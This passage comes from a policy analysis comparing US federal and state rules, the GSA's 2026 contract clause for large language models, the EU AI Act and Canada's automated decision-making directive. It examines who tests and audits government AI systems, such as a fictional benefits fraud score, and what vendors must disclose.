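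OMB dealt with this variety by prescribing procedures and leaving the substantive decisions to the agencies. Friedler and Selbst give two good reasons for this approach. The one technical office at OMB could not oversee thousands of uses, and medical staff can judge a medical model better than budget officials can. But an agency can follow every step and still reach almost any conclusion. For example, the memoranda require the benefits agency to test its fraud score, but they set no limit on how many honest claimants the score may flag.

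The first inventories under M-24-10 show how differently agencies used this freedom. The VA listed 229 uses, 145 of them rights-impacting or safety-impacting, and obtained deadline extensions for almost all of these. Friedler and Selbst found the assessments it did complete extensive and thoughtful. In the entry for its suicide-risk model, the VA warned that clinicians might rely on the estimate too much and acknowledged that the model's performance was getting worse over time. The Justice Department listed 240 uses, 140 of them rights-impacting or safety-impacting, and took no extensions. It gave the key risks as "None" for every use in operation that it had to assess. These included biometric systems and ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system whose problems had appeared in a report the department itself funded.

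This comparison covers only what the two agencies wrote, and the Justice Department may have done testing that its entries don't mention. But on paper the department was more punctual than the other agency, and an official who checked only deadlines and completed fields would have preferred its inventory, so OMB would have had to read the answers and object to them.

Friedler and Selbst conclude that the memoranda will be effective only if each administration enforces its own rules, with help from public attention and advocacy groups. Friedler contributed to the 2024 memorandum while working at the White House, so their praise for its lasting influence deserves some caution. That role also makes their criticism more persuasive when they concede that M-24-10 may have left more oversight to future administrations than its drafters intended.

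### State laws

The OMB memoranda cover only federal agencies, so some states have written their own rules. Friedler and Selbst mention that Maryland law requires a governance document on the state's use of AI. A duty to evaluate particular systems goes further, but New York and Texas show that it can be fragile or limited.

New York's LOADinG Act (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government), which became law in December 2024, created such a duty. The relevant section, the New York State Legislature's *Impact assessments*, required a state agency to "conduct or have conducted" an assessment at least every two years and before any material change, so the agency could have hired an outsider to do the work. The legislature repealed the duty in February 2025, restored it for all government agencies that December and repealed it again in February 2026. Neither version took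 effect, according to the Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act*, a critical history of the law.

The remaining provisions mostly protect public employees, whom agencies may not displace with AI. They also require an inventory of AI systems and disclosure of automated tools used in employment decisions. The New York State Senate's *S. 8831* applies the disclosure duty to local governments and public universities only "to the extent feasible". The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, objects that the job protections discourage automation. Its chronology is useful regardless, because copies of the repealed sections are still online and readers could easily mistake them for current law.

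Since September 1, 2025, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964* has required an assessment of any "heightened scrutiny" system that a state agency uses. This means AI specifically intended to make a decision about access to a government service, or to be a controlling factor in one. The assessment must cover the system's limitations, how the agency or vendor governs information, and the risk of unlawful harm to members of protected groups. The Texas Department of Information Resources must also set minimum standards for state and local bodies, including a requirement to document a system's performance before deployment and whenever the system, its data or its purpose materially changes.

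Unlike the federal memoranda, the Texas law binds vendors directly. If the attorney general finds a violation and the vendor does not fix it after two notices, each allowing 30 days, the agency may void the contract. A vendor that loses more than one contract this way can be barred from state business. No federal memorandum contains a comparable penalty.

The law is less demanding about evaluation. It does not require an independent reviewer, and it assigns the assessment to the agency "or" the vendor, so a company can apparently assess its own product. It also exempts AI that performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for someone else's assessment. The law would clearly cover a Texas agency that automatically suspended payments when a score exceeded 80. If a caseworker read the file first, the agency could argue that the score was only preparation, much as Homeland Security has argued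 about its own tools. The agency's or vendor's assessment is confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, so a claimant who asked for it would not get it.

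## The 2026 US contract clause for large language models

OMB's memoranda set goals for federal agencies' AI contracts but leave most of the wording to each agency. At the end of September 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that the whole federal government can buy from, issued a standard clause for products that use large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots. The clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. It is mainly meant to protect government data, but it also gives agencies some testing rights.

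GSA adopted the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its own purchasing regulation that can take effect before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the clause remains policy until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation, and that contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. GSA meant the clause for its government-wide contracts, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's summary of the June draft. An agency that buys an LLM under its own contract would probably have to copy the terms into that contract.

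### Which products the clause covers

The clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, a generative assistant, an agentic system (one that carries out tasks in several steps), a document or productivity tool that contains an LLM, or a similar product. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the LLM must be a material feature of the product, and government data must go into it or come out of it. If the vendor uses an LLM only in its internal systems, the clause is automatically deleted from the contract.

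The clause's terms do not depend on how a system could affect people. The same testing terms cover a chatbot that drafts press releases and one that summarizes claimants' medical files. They do not cover the fictional fraud score if it is a conventional statistical model, so the agency would have to rely on whatever it negotiated under M-25-22. The same is true of facial recognition and most other high-impact uses that don't involve an LLM.

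The clause expressly covers document and productivity tools, which helps with AI inside ordinary software that agencies can easily overlook. For example, an agency can have testing rights over a word processor's summarizing feature even if nobody has classified the use.

### Which subcontractors it binds

M-25-22 has no general requirement that contractors pass its testing terms on to subcontractors. Under the GSA clause, the main contractor must pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor an LLM that processes government data as part of the product. A company counts as a subcontractor only if it processes, transmits or handles government data itself.

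A developer's duties therefore depend on where the model runs. Suppose an integrator sells the benefits agency an assistant that summarizes medical files. If the assistant sends each file to the developer's servers, the developer handles government data and the clause applies to it. If the integrator instead downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and runs it on its own servers, the developer never receives the files. It then has no duties to the agency under the clause, even though it may be the only company that knows what the training data contained.

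The main contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause. It must make best efforts to vet and oversee its subcontractors, and it must report any material violation to the contracting officer within 72 hours. It can show compliance partly through subcontractors' attestations, which are first-party claims and only as reliable as the checks behind them. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, so a vendor can't use a click-through license to block a test that the clause allows.

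### What the vendor must provide for testing

In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) recommends that private companies copy the clause's testing terms, but points out that many of them are qualified. The table sorts the terms by strength.

| What the agency gets | Strength of the duty | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| The right to run its own automated tests on the system as deployed and configured | Firm | Covers automated tests |
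| Tools and interfaces for those tests | Best efforts | Vendor may try and fail |
| Summary of recorded intermediate actions, choices between models, sources retrieved and human reviewers' access | Firm | Only what the system does and records |
| The same summary, if the system can't produce it when the agency awards the contract | Best efforts to develop it | Vendor provides an interim method |
| Notice of a harmful change, within seven calendar days | Firm | Runs from the day the vendor identifies the change |
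| Access to a successor model alongside the old one, for at least 30 days (major version) or 15 days (minor version) | Reasonable efforts | Applies before the vendor discontinues or replaces a model |
| Notice that an outside supplier is retiring a model, within five business days | Firm | Runs from the day the vendor receives the supplier's notice |
| Access to that supplier's successor model | Best efforts | As soon as it becomes available |

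Most of the vendor's firm duties concern information. When the agency needs something it can run tests on, the vendor usually only has to try to provide it. Lawyers often treat "best efforts" as the stricter of the two phrases, although some American courts see little difference. Under either phrase, a vendor that tried properly and failed may not be in breach. An agency that must have a test interface should therefore demand a working one before it signs.

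The right to test the system as deployed is probably the most valuable item. An integrator adds its own instructions, document search and filters to a model, and any of these can cause errors. Suppose the assistant reads only the first 200 pages of a medical file and the decisive diagnosis is on page 250. Only a test of the assistant, not the bare model, would reveal the problem. Zava suggests trying the test interface during a pilot, since a demonstration on a separate copy of the model doesn't show how the real service behaves.

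But the right belongs to the government. The agency could presumably hire a university team to run the tests, though these terms would not entitle a researcher or a claimant's lawyer to access.

The records of intermediate actions are more useful for examining a single decision. If a claimant appeals, the log might show that the assistant never retrieved the page with the diagnosis. It would not show why the model emphasized one document over another, and the clause describes the summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The vendor must make the summary available through a documented programming interface, so an auditor could collect the records for many cases without requesting each one.

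The seven-day notice covers changes that materially increase bias, weaken safeguards, or make the output less accurate or truthful. The vendor must describe the change, its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it and what harm the vendor found. The seven days start when the vendor identifies the change. If an update on November 2 made the assistant omit diagnoses and the vendor noticed on January 11, the notice would be due on January 18, eleven weeks after the update. Because a vendor that never checks for such changes might never have to send a notice, the agency can protect itself by regularly repeating its own tests.

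The clause also requires deletion that could hinder later audits. When the contract closes, the vendor must permanently delete government data and custom developments, including fine-tuned model weights, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. This protects claimants' privacy but can destroy evidence. If a claimant challenged a denial a year later, nobody could rerun the customized assistant that had summarized the file. An agency that expects appeals or an audit should direct the vendor in writing, before closeout, to keep the material needed for them.

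### When an upstream supplier retires a model

Integrators often depend on a developer that can retire a model at any time. Zava gives the example of the AI company Anthropic, which told developers on September 30, 2026, that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. Anthropic recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement.

Suppose the benefits agency's medical-file assistant runs on the older model. The agency's contracting officer added the clause to the contract on September 29, which GSA's memo already allowed. The integrator needs until November 9 to adapt its product to the new model. The dates are then as follows:

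- **September 30:** The integrator receives the developer's notice, 61 days before the retirement.
- **October 7:** The integrator's five business days run out, and it tells the agency. There are 54 days left.
- **October 31:** This is the last day on which access to the new version would still give the agency 30 days to test it.
- **November 9:** The agency gets access, with 21 days left.
- **November 30:** The old model stops working.

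The integrator has met its firm duty by passing on the notice in time. If it made its best efforts to provide access as soon as it could, it has probably met its other duty too. The 30-day period does not help the agency, because an outside supplier controls the retirement. The clause may also flow down to that supplier, but the agency has no contract with the supplier and would have to work through the integrator.

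The agency can still learn a lot if it prepares. Suppose it has 500 closed medical files and a list of the facts that decided each claim. Between October 7 and November 9, its staff can run the files through the old version, check the summaries and save the results. On November 9 they can start on the new version. If checking a summary takes 20 minutes, checking all 500 takes about 167 hours, or 21 working days for one person. With two federal holidays, there are only 13 working days before the retirement, so the agency needs at least two people. They can find out whether the new version omits more of the decisive facts than the old one, and whether it has trouble with inputs such as scanned documents.

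They can't learn much about rare errors. If the new version made a dangerous mistake in one file out of 1,000, a test on 500 files would have about a 61 percent chance of never showing it. They also can't see in three weeks whether caseworkers catch the new version's mistakes, or whether more claimants win their appeals. After November 30, they can't go back to the old model for a comparison they forgot to make.

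Vendors can also withdraw the tools used for testing. OpenAI scheduled its Evals service, which developers use to test models, to shut down on the same day, November 30. An agency that had built its tests there would have had to move them while evaluating the new model.

If the new version does badly, the agency can't make the developer keep the old one. It can suspend the assistant and have caseworkers read the files themselves, or ask the integrator for a different model, which would also need testing. If the agency has cut its staff because the assistant saved time, it will be under strong pressure to accept the new version anyway.

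### From the March draft to the final text

GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, published on March 6, 2026, was much broader. It required the clause in all contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", so it would have covered the fraud score. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* explained that the draft also applied to AI that a contractor used while performing a contract, even if the government never received the tool. Under the draft, contractors could use only American AI systems.

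The proposed clause already included most of the testing terms in some form. According to JD Supra's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*, it required vendors to summarize intermediate reasoning steps, provide access to successor models, let the government evaluate their systems and give advance notice of material changes. Under the final clause, vendors can give notice of a harmful change after it has taken effect. This is a considerable loss for an agency that wants to test a changed system before its caseworkers rely on it.

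Companies objected to the draft and to having only two weeks to comment on it. GSA extended the deadline to April 3 and postponed the clause, as GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported. GSA (2026) promised to consider the comments but not to respond to them formally.

The second draft, dated June 17, covered only LLMs that process government data, so it no longer covered the fraud score or any other system without an LLM. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) listed several concessions to vendors, including a trade-secret exception to the duty to provide documentation. GSA also replaced the American-only rule with a duty to maximize the use of LLMs from US companies.

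The June draft was stricter in other respects. Its duties extended through the entire supply chain, to developers, operators, integrators and service providers that might have no contract with the government (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). It also widened the definition of an LLM to include the environment in which the model runs, according to Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*. That change is sensible for testing, since errors often come from the surrounding software.

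GSA received more than 75 comments on this draft. Many concerned who should answer for a model that one company builds and another sells. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, quoted Palantir as calling it "irrational" to hold a platform provider to standards for models it does not control. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule and disputed the agency's authority to make a government-wide rule. The chip company Nvidia objected that publishers of open models may never handle government data or deal with the government, so they could not meet the duties and the rule would shut their models out of federal contracts.

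The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement represents companies that make a significant share of all sales through GSA contracts, according to its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). It argued that contractors can answer only for matters within their control and can't force a model's developer to disclose intermediate steps. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), another contractors' group, welcomed the June draft's protection of contractors' intellectual property, but called the flow-down to open-weight developers unworkable and asked GSA to phase the clause in.

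GSA accepted much of this. The final clause binds subcontractors according to whether they handle government data, which is close to Nvidia's proposal that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The main contractor must report intermediate steps only if the system records them. However, the main contractor must now use best efforts to vet its AI subcontractors, a stricter standard than the due diligence required in the June draft, as Will reported.

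Nvidia's principle makes sense for protecting data but makes less sense for evaluation, because the company that trained a model knows things about it that the company handling the files does not. Palantir's objection is also partly valid, since an integrator can't repair someone else's model. But the integrator chose the model, can test it, and is often the only company under contract with the agency, which then has nobody else to turn to if the integrator's duties are weak.

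### The dispute over "unsolicited ideological content"

A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only LLMs that follow its "unbiased AI principles". The March draft of the clause called for vendors to make commercial efforts to comply with these principles, and described the goal as a nonpartisan tool that does not favor "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. The June draft still contained requirements based on the principles. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology and two other advocacy groups told GSA that these requirements were one of their main concerns.

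The final clause drops the list of principles. Vendors must make reasonable efforts to have the LLM prioritize "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" when users ask for facts or analysis. They must still supply, on request, documentation and testing methods related to the principles. The government also reserves the right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses.

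Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, was relieved that most of the language on the principles had been removed. Tillipman considers the requirement technically and contractually unworkable, but acknowledged that the executive order limited what GSA could do. Will also reports that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology expected the reduced version to do much less harm, although an administration with a political agenda could still interpret "objectivity" broadly.

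Corynne McSherry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, supports testing LLMs for bias but objected to mentioning such testing in the same sentence as ideological content. McSherry did not know exactly what "ideological content" meant and worried that officials could apply the label to some content and then refuse to work with a vendor.

The lack of a definition is a serious problem for testing as well as for free speech. A tester could ask an LLM a thousand neutral questions and count the answers that bring up politics, but someone would first have to decide what counts as politics. If a claimant asks the benefits agency's chatbot why disability rates differ between racial groups, one official might consider an answer ideological if it mentions discrimination, while another might consider it inaccurate if it doesn't. Without a definition, vendors can't check their products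 in advance, and auditors can't say whether the government's own test was fair.

The final clause also lets the government suspend an LLM at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the performance problems. The broader power is useful if a system starts to harm claimants, because the agency can stop it without first proving a fault. But a vendor could also lose its business with the agency over a result on an undefined test, and vendors may adjust their models to produce whatever they think officials want to read.

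When GSA issued the clause, it did not publicly explain what the phrase means. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency had been "highly collaborative" and had clarified definitions and contractors' obligations. GSA does not expect to publish a line-by-line list of its changes. The formal rulemaking will include another round of public comment, but GSA had not set a date for that round when it issued the clause.

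## How European Union and Canadian rules divide evaluation

The US memoranda leave vendors' duties to be set by contract. The European Union sets them in the AI Act, a statute that binds companies directly and allows regulators to fine them. Canada's approach is closer to the American one in that it instructs federal departments, but it requires them to consult an expert about their more consequential systems and publish the expert's findings.

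Suppose a benefits agency in an EU country buys the fraud-scoring software. The Act's list of sensitive uses, Annex III, includes AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, so the software is almost certainly a high-risk AI system. The vendor is what the Act calls the provider because it puts the system on the market under its own name, even though it licensed the model from another firm. The agency is the deployer because it uses the system.

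### The dates after the 2026 amendments

In December 2026 neither the agency nor the vendor has to meet the high-risk requirements yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days before that deadline, postponed them. The dates are now:

- **December 2, 2027:** systems with an Annex III use, such as benefits, hiring, policing or migration
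- **August 2, 2028:** high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices
- **August 2, 2030:** systems for public authorities that were on the market before the relevant date above, unless a significant design change brings them under the rules sooner

The December 2, 2027 deadline applies to new hiring software, but not to medical devices or to most systems that public bodies already use. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026), an audit of a public employment agency in Barcelona, instead gives that date as the deadline for high-risk systems in general.

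The 2030 date also applies to copies sold later, because it depends on when the vendor sold the first one. A vendor could sell its software to one agency in November 2027 and the same version to ten more in 2029, and none of the agencies would have to comply until August 2030. This gives vendors a reason to leave an old design unchanged, even though the model's accuracy may drift.

The postponement also covers only the Act's rules on classification, its technical requirements, and the duties of providers and deployers. The articles on conformity assessment, monitoring by the vendor and access for rights authorities have formally applied since August 2, 2026, though they have little effect yet. For example, an equality body can now ask for a vendor's documentation, but no vendor has to write it until December 2027.

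The European Union blamed the delay on late technical standards and on member states that were slow to set up their authorities. Because of the delay, there is no evidence yet on whether agencies and vendors comply.

### Where the vendor assesses itself

Before selling the software, the vendor must write technical documentation showing how the system meets the Act's requirements, including those for data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The documentation is for regulators and official assessors. The Act entitles the agency to instructions for use, which must state the system's accuracy and known limitations, but not to the full documentation.

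The vendor then carries out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets those requirements. For a fraud score, the vendor does this internally. *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, Springlex's copy of that part of the Act, sets out three steps. The vendor verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match the documentation.

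If everything is in order, the vendor signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark (the EU's general label for products that meet its rules) and registers the system. No outsider has to read anything before the sale. The Act does call for an outside assessor for some other systems, as the European Commission's *Article 43* explains:

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| AI for benefits, hiring, education, policing, migration, courts or critical infrastructure | The vendor |
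| Biometric AI, if the vendor fully applied the official technical standards | The vendor or a notified body, as the vendor prefers |
| Biometric AI, if the standards don't exist or the vendor did not fully apply them | A notified body |
| The same biometric AI, if police, immigration or asylum authorities will use it | The market surveillance authority, in place of a notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |

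A notified body is an assessment organization, usually a private company, that a national authority has approved. A market surveillance authority is a national regulator that checks products already on sale and can order companies to fix or withdraw them. Biometric AI here means systems that identify people remotely, sort them into categories or infer their emotions.

Under the biometric rules, every vendor of a biometric system needs an outside assessor until the official standards exist. After that, a vendor that follows the standards in full can choose to assess itself, so the standards will reduce the amount of outside checking.

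One argument for self-assessment is that the vendor knows the system best and notified bodies with AI expertise are scarce. The Act allows the European Commission to extend outside assessment to the other Annex III uses, but requires it to consider whether notified bodies have the capacity and how well self-assessment is working. Self-assessment also produces a signed declaration, backed by a file that regulators can demand, which is stronger evidence than an accuracy figure in a sales presentation.

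But the vendor still tests its own system, using metrics and thresholds that the Act requires it to choose in advance. If it chose overall accuracy and a threshold of 90 percent, the fictional fraud software could pass with its 94 percent, despite all the honest claimants it flags. A competent regulator would probably object to that metric, but only after reviewing the file, and by then the agency might have been suspending payments for years.

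### Getting information from the model's developer

The vendor in this case can't document a model that another firm built and treats as a trade secret. Article 25 of the Act addresses this by requiring the vendor and any company that supplies a model, tool or component for a high-risk system to make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply with the Act. Since the 2026 amendments, regulators can fine companies that fail to do this.

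US federal policy has nothing as broad as Article 25. Even the GSA clause covers only developers that handle government data, while Article 25 applies whether or not the developer ever sees a claimant's file. Article 25's main exception is for free and open-source components, but the exception doesn't extend to general-purpose AI models, so the publisher of an open-weight language model is apparently covered.

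However, the agency is not a party to this agreement, which exists to let the vendor comply. If the vendor negotiates badly or the developer stalls, Article 25 gives the agency no right to demand the training data or test results itself.

Article 25 also covers tools that an agency puts to a new purpose, a case US policy handles poorly. If an agency buys a general writing assistant and then uses it to decide which claims to reject, the change of purpose makes the system high-risk and the agency its legal provider. The agency must then produce the technical documentation and carry out the conformity assessment.

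According to the amended text in EduVerse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the original company must supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. It has none of these duties if it clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of service might be enough, and most sensible lawyers will add it. An agency that ignores that sentence would then have all the duties of a provider without a right to the information it needs to fulfill them.

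### What the agency must do

The agency's own duties are mostly about using the system properly. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires it to follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and make sure any input data it controls are relevant and representative. The agency must also tell claimants that it uses the software in decisions about them. It may not use the system if it finds that the system isn't in the EU's register.

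The agency must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the software endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the vendor and the market surveillance authority and stop using the software. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them. Six months is short for benefits cases, because an agency that kept logs only that long might have deleted the record of a claimant's score before an appeal reached a court after a year.

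Article 26 does not require the agency to test the software before using it, which is the largest difference from the American rules. A European agency can rely on the vendor's declaration and start scoring claims without running the software on its own closed cases. Leaving testing to the vendor makes sense for a product that works the same way everywhere, but a fraud score works differently in different places, and the vendor may have tested it on another country's claimants.

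Before first use, a public body must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. The exception is AI for critical infrastructure. The assessment must describe:

- the process in which the agency will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how humans will oversee the system
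- what the agency will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain

The agency sends the result to the market surveillance authority on a standard form, but it needs neither the authority's approval nor a review by anyone outside the project. The assessment does not have to include an error rate. For the risks of harm, Article 27 requires the agency to take into account the information the vendor provides, so poor testing by the vendor can make the assessment wrong too. The agency may even rely on an existing assessment by the vendor if the cases are similar.

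Digital rights groups feared that the 2026 amendments would remove these assessments, but *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by EDRi, a network of such groups, reports that the assessments survived pressure to weaken or abolish them. EDRi still worries that agencies may now refer to the data protection assessment that EU privacy law already requires, or copy parts of it. Avoiding duplicate paperwork is reasonable, and the amendment allows it only where the earlier document already meets the duty. But a data protection assessment of the fraud score could thoroughly cover who may see the medical files without addressing honest claimants' loss of two months of income.

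### After the sale

For as long as the software is in use, the vendor must monitor it, collecting and analyzing performance data to check whether it still complies. The text of the duty, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, includes data that "may be provided by deployers". The duty is weak here because the vendor depends on the agency for some of this data. The vendor can count how many claims scored above 80, but it can't calculate how many of those claimants were honest unless the agency sends it the outcomes, such as which suspensions officials later reversed.

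The plan for this monitoring is part of the technical documentation. The Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template for the plan, but the 2026 amendments replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2, 2027, three months before the duties begin.

Article 77 gives some outsiders access. It covers public bodies that enforce fundamental rights law, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Austrian government's guidance, explains that such a body's enforcement or supervisory powers must come from national legislation. Universities, newspapers and claimants' lawyers do not qualify.

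The amendments changed how a rights body gets the documentation of an Annex III system. In the old version, which the European Commission's *Article 77* page still shows, the rights body could request the documentation itself and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. In the current version, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 77*, it asks that authority, which must obtain the material from the vendor or the agency where necessary. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether someone broke the law, the rights body can ask the authority to organize a technical test of the system and must be closely involved in the test.

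EDRi counts this among the safeguards that the amendments weakened or complicated. The extra step may be minor where the authority is well run, and vendors may find it harder to ignore the regulator that can take their products off the market. The new wording also covers "any information", not only documentation, and requires a machine-readable format. But access now depends on an office that several member states were late in setting up. Rights bodies keep whatever power other laws give them to question companies and agencies directly, so a data protection authority loses less than an equality body with weak powers of its own.

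### The EU model clauses

A European agency that wants more than the Act gives it has to ask for it in the contract. The EU has published standard clauses for this purpose, based on terms that the city of Amsterdam developed to buy algorithmic systems before the AI Act existed. *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Naves, 2023), a lawyer's draft for discussion, adapted these terms for public buyers across the EU. An update in March 2025 aligned the clauses with the final Act. Public bodies do not have to use them (Inside Privacy, *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*).

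The full version, the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), fills several of the gaps described above. The vendor must hand over the technical documentation on delivery, in enough detail for the agency "or a third party" to judge whether the system complies. If the agency asks, the vendor must test the system in the agency's own environment. The vendor must keep the logs during the contract and give them to the agency at the end. It must also hand over the data sets it used, although the parties can agree on exceptions.

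The audit clause is the strongest part. The agency may audit the vendor once a year, and again after any substantial modification. It can conduct the audit itself or hire an independent auditor. The vendor must provide all the information the agency requires, explain its risk management, make staff available for interviews and give access to its premises.

The clause also settles who pays, a common cause of disputes. The agency pays the auditor and gives the vendor a reasonable fee for its costs, unless the audit shows that the vendor broke its obligations. The vendor cannot stop cooperating because of a dispute over the amount. The agency writes a report, sets a deadline for repairs and may publish the conclusions. Under M-25-22, by contrast, a US contract can limit the agency to sharing test results internally.

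The clauses also have weaknesses. The audit covers whether the vendor kept its promises, not whether caseworkers use the score properly. No term requires the vendor to pass the audit rights on to the model's developer. The vendor's help with the fundamental rights impact assessment is optional, as is its help explaining individual decisions, which the claimant who scored 86 needs. An agency that chooses the explanation clause gets extensive information, including source code and the reasons for choosing the model, and may share what the affected person needs to know.

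The agency also has to fill in some blanks, including the annex on the required level of accuracy, which contains only a heading and an instruction to describe that level. If the agency copies in the vendor's figure of 94 percent, the bad software will satisfy the contract. The agency would do better to limit the share of honest claimants that the software may flag.

The EU model clauses have a lighter version for systems that are not high-risk. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, objected that this version had no default terms on audit, corrective action or quality management, and expected most purchases to use it. Buyers would have to write those terms themselves, and those with the least expertise are the least likely to do so. Vendors would also have another reason to argue that their products are not high-risk.

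An agency buying now can use the full clauses to oblige a vendor to supply documentation in 2026 that the Act will not require until December 2027, or until 2030 for a system already on the market. Without such terms, a vendor may withhold this kind of information. Galdón-Clavell found that the Barcelona employment agency's vendor had disclosed neither its matching method nor any fairness tests to the agency or the auditor.

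### Canada's impact levels and peer review

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* comes from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets administrative policy for federal departments. Departments have had to comply since April 2020, and the Treasury Board has amended the directive several times, including in June 2025. It covers systems that make administrative decisions about people or businesses, or that help officials make them. Having a human make the decision, a defense Homeland Security has used for dozens of tools, would therefore not by itself exempt a system from the Canadian rules. Like the OMB memoranda, the directive doesn't bind vendors directly.

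A department starts with the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system's purpose, data, effects and safeguards. It must publish the results before the system goes into use. The answers produce a score, which puts the system on one of four levels:

| Level | Likely effect of the decisions | Peer review | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | None | The software |
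| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | At least one expert | The software |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | At least one expert | A human |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | At least two experts | A human |

If a department earns at least 80 percent of the available points for safeguards, such as consultation and data checks, Canada's scoring method deducts 15 percent from the system's impact score. Level II ends at 50 percent of the maximum impact score, so a system that scored 55 percent would drop from level III to level II, and the department could then let the software decide alone. Good safeguards deserve some credit, but the people who want the system also fill in the questionnaire, and a wrong suspension has the same effect on a claimant at either level.

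The peer reviewer can be a qualified expert from a government institution, university or non-governmental organization, or a specialist company that the department hires. The department can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. It must publish the full review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into use.

The department picks the reviewer and may pay for the work, and the reviewer can be a civil servant from elsewhere in government, so this review is not always a third-party audit. It is still much better than the American review by a colleague, mainly because it is published. An expert who signs a public document risks their reputation, and other experts can object to what it says. But the department can choose to publish only a summary, which gives those experts less to examine.

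The directive also requires a department to obtain and safeguard every released version of the proprietary software components it uses. The government must retain the right to access and test them when an audit, investigation or court case requires it, and to authorize outsiders to do so, with protection against unauthorized disclosure. If a claimant challenged a two-year-old decision, an auditor could rerun the version that produced it, whereas under the GSA clause a customized model might have been deleted by then. The Canadian rule suits software that a department installs on its own machines, but it is hard to see how a department could obtain a copy of a large language model that runs only on the developer's servers.

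The evidence on compliance is discouraging. In 2024 Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, published a register of nearly 300 uses of AI and automation by the federal government. At the time, the government's site had fewer than 20 impact assessments. Many of the other uses may have been exempt because they involved no administrative decision or were older than the directive, but the gap is too wide to accept that explanation without a list of which uses were exempt and why.

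### Who tests, who checks and what the vendor hands over

| Rules | Who tests before use | Who checks the tester | What the vendor must hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memoranda | The agency | A reviewer within the agency, who may see only the impact assessment | Whatever the contract requires, which should include access and time for testing |
| EU AI Act | The vendor | Usually nobody before the sale; a notified body for some biometric systems and regulated products | Instructions for use to the agency; technical documentation to regulators |
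| EU AI Act with the full model clauses | The vendor, in the agency's environment if the agency asks | The agency or an auditor it hires, up to once a year and after major changes | Technical documentation, logs, data sets, interviews and access to premises |
| Canadian directive | The department | One or two experts from level II upward, with published findings | Released versions of the software, and access for audits and investigations |

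Like the US memoranda, the EU and Canadian rules set no limit on how many honest people a fraud score may flag, so that number depends on whether someone measures it and has a reason to object. In the EU, the vendor must test the system but doesn't have the agency's case files. In Canada, the department must do the testing and already has the files. If the department has filled in the questionnaire, a reviewer who asks for the error rate could also put it in a public document.

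## What vendors disclose in writing

Auditors of a purchased system, whether Canadian peer reviewers or American inspectors general, usually start with what the vendor has written about it. They need these documents to decide what to test, though documents can't prove that a system works. M-24-18, the 2024 purchasing memorandum that OMB has since replaced, lists in detail what to ask vendors for.

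### The eight categories in M-24-18

OMB told agencies to consider demanding eight kinds of information from vendors of rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI. The table applies them to the fictional fraud software.

| Information | Question it helps an auditor answer | What remains unknown without it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance, including real-world results for demographic groups | Does the software wrongly flag some groups more often than others? | Whether a good average hides a bad result for one group, unless the agency runs its own test |
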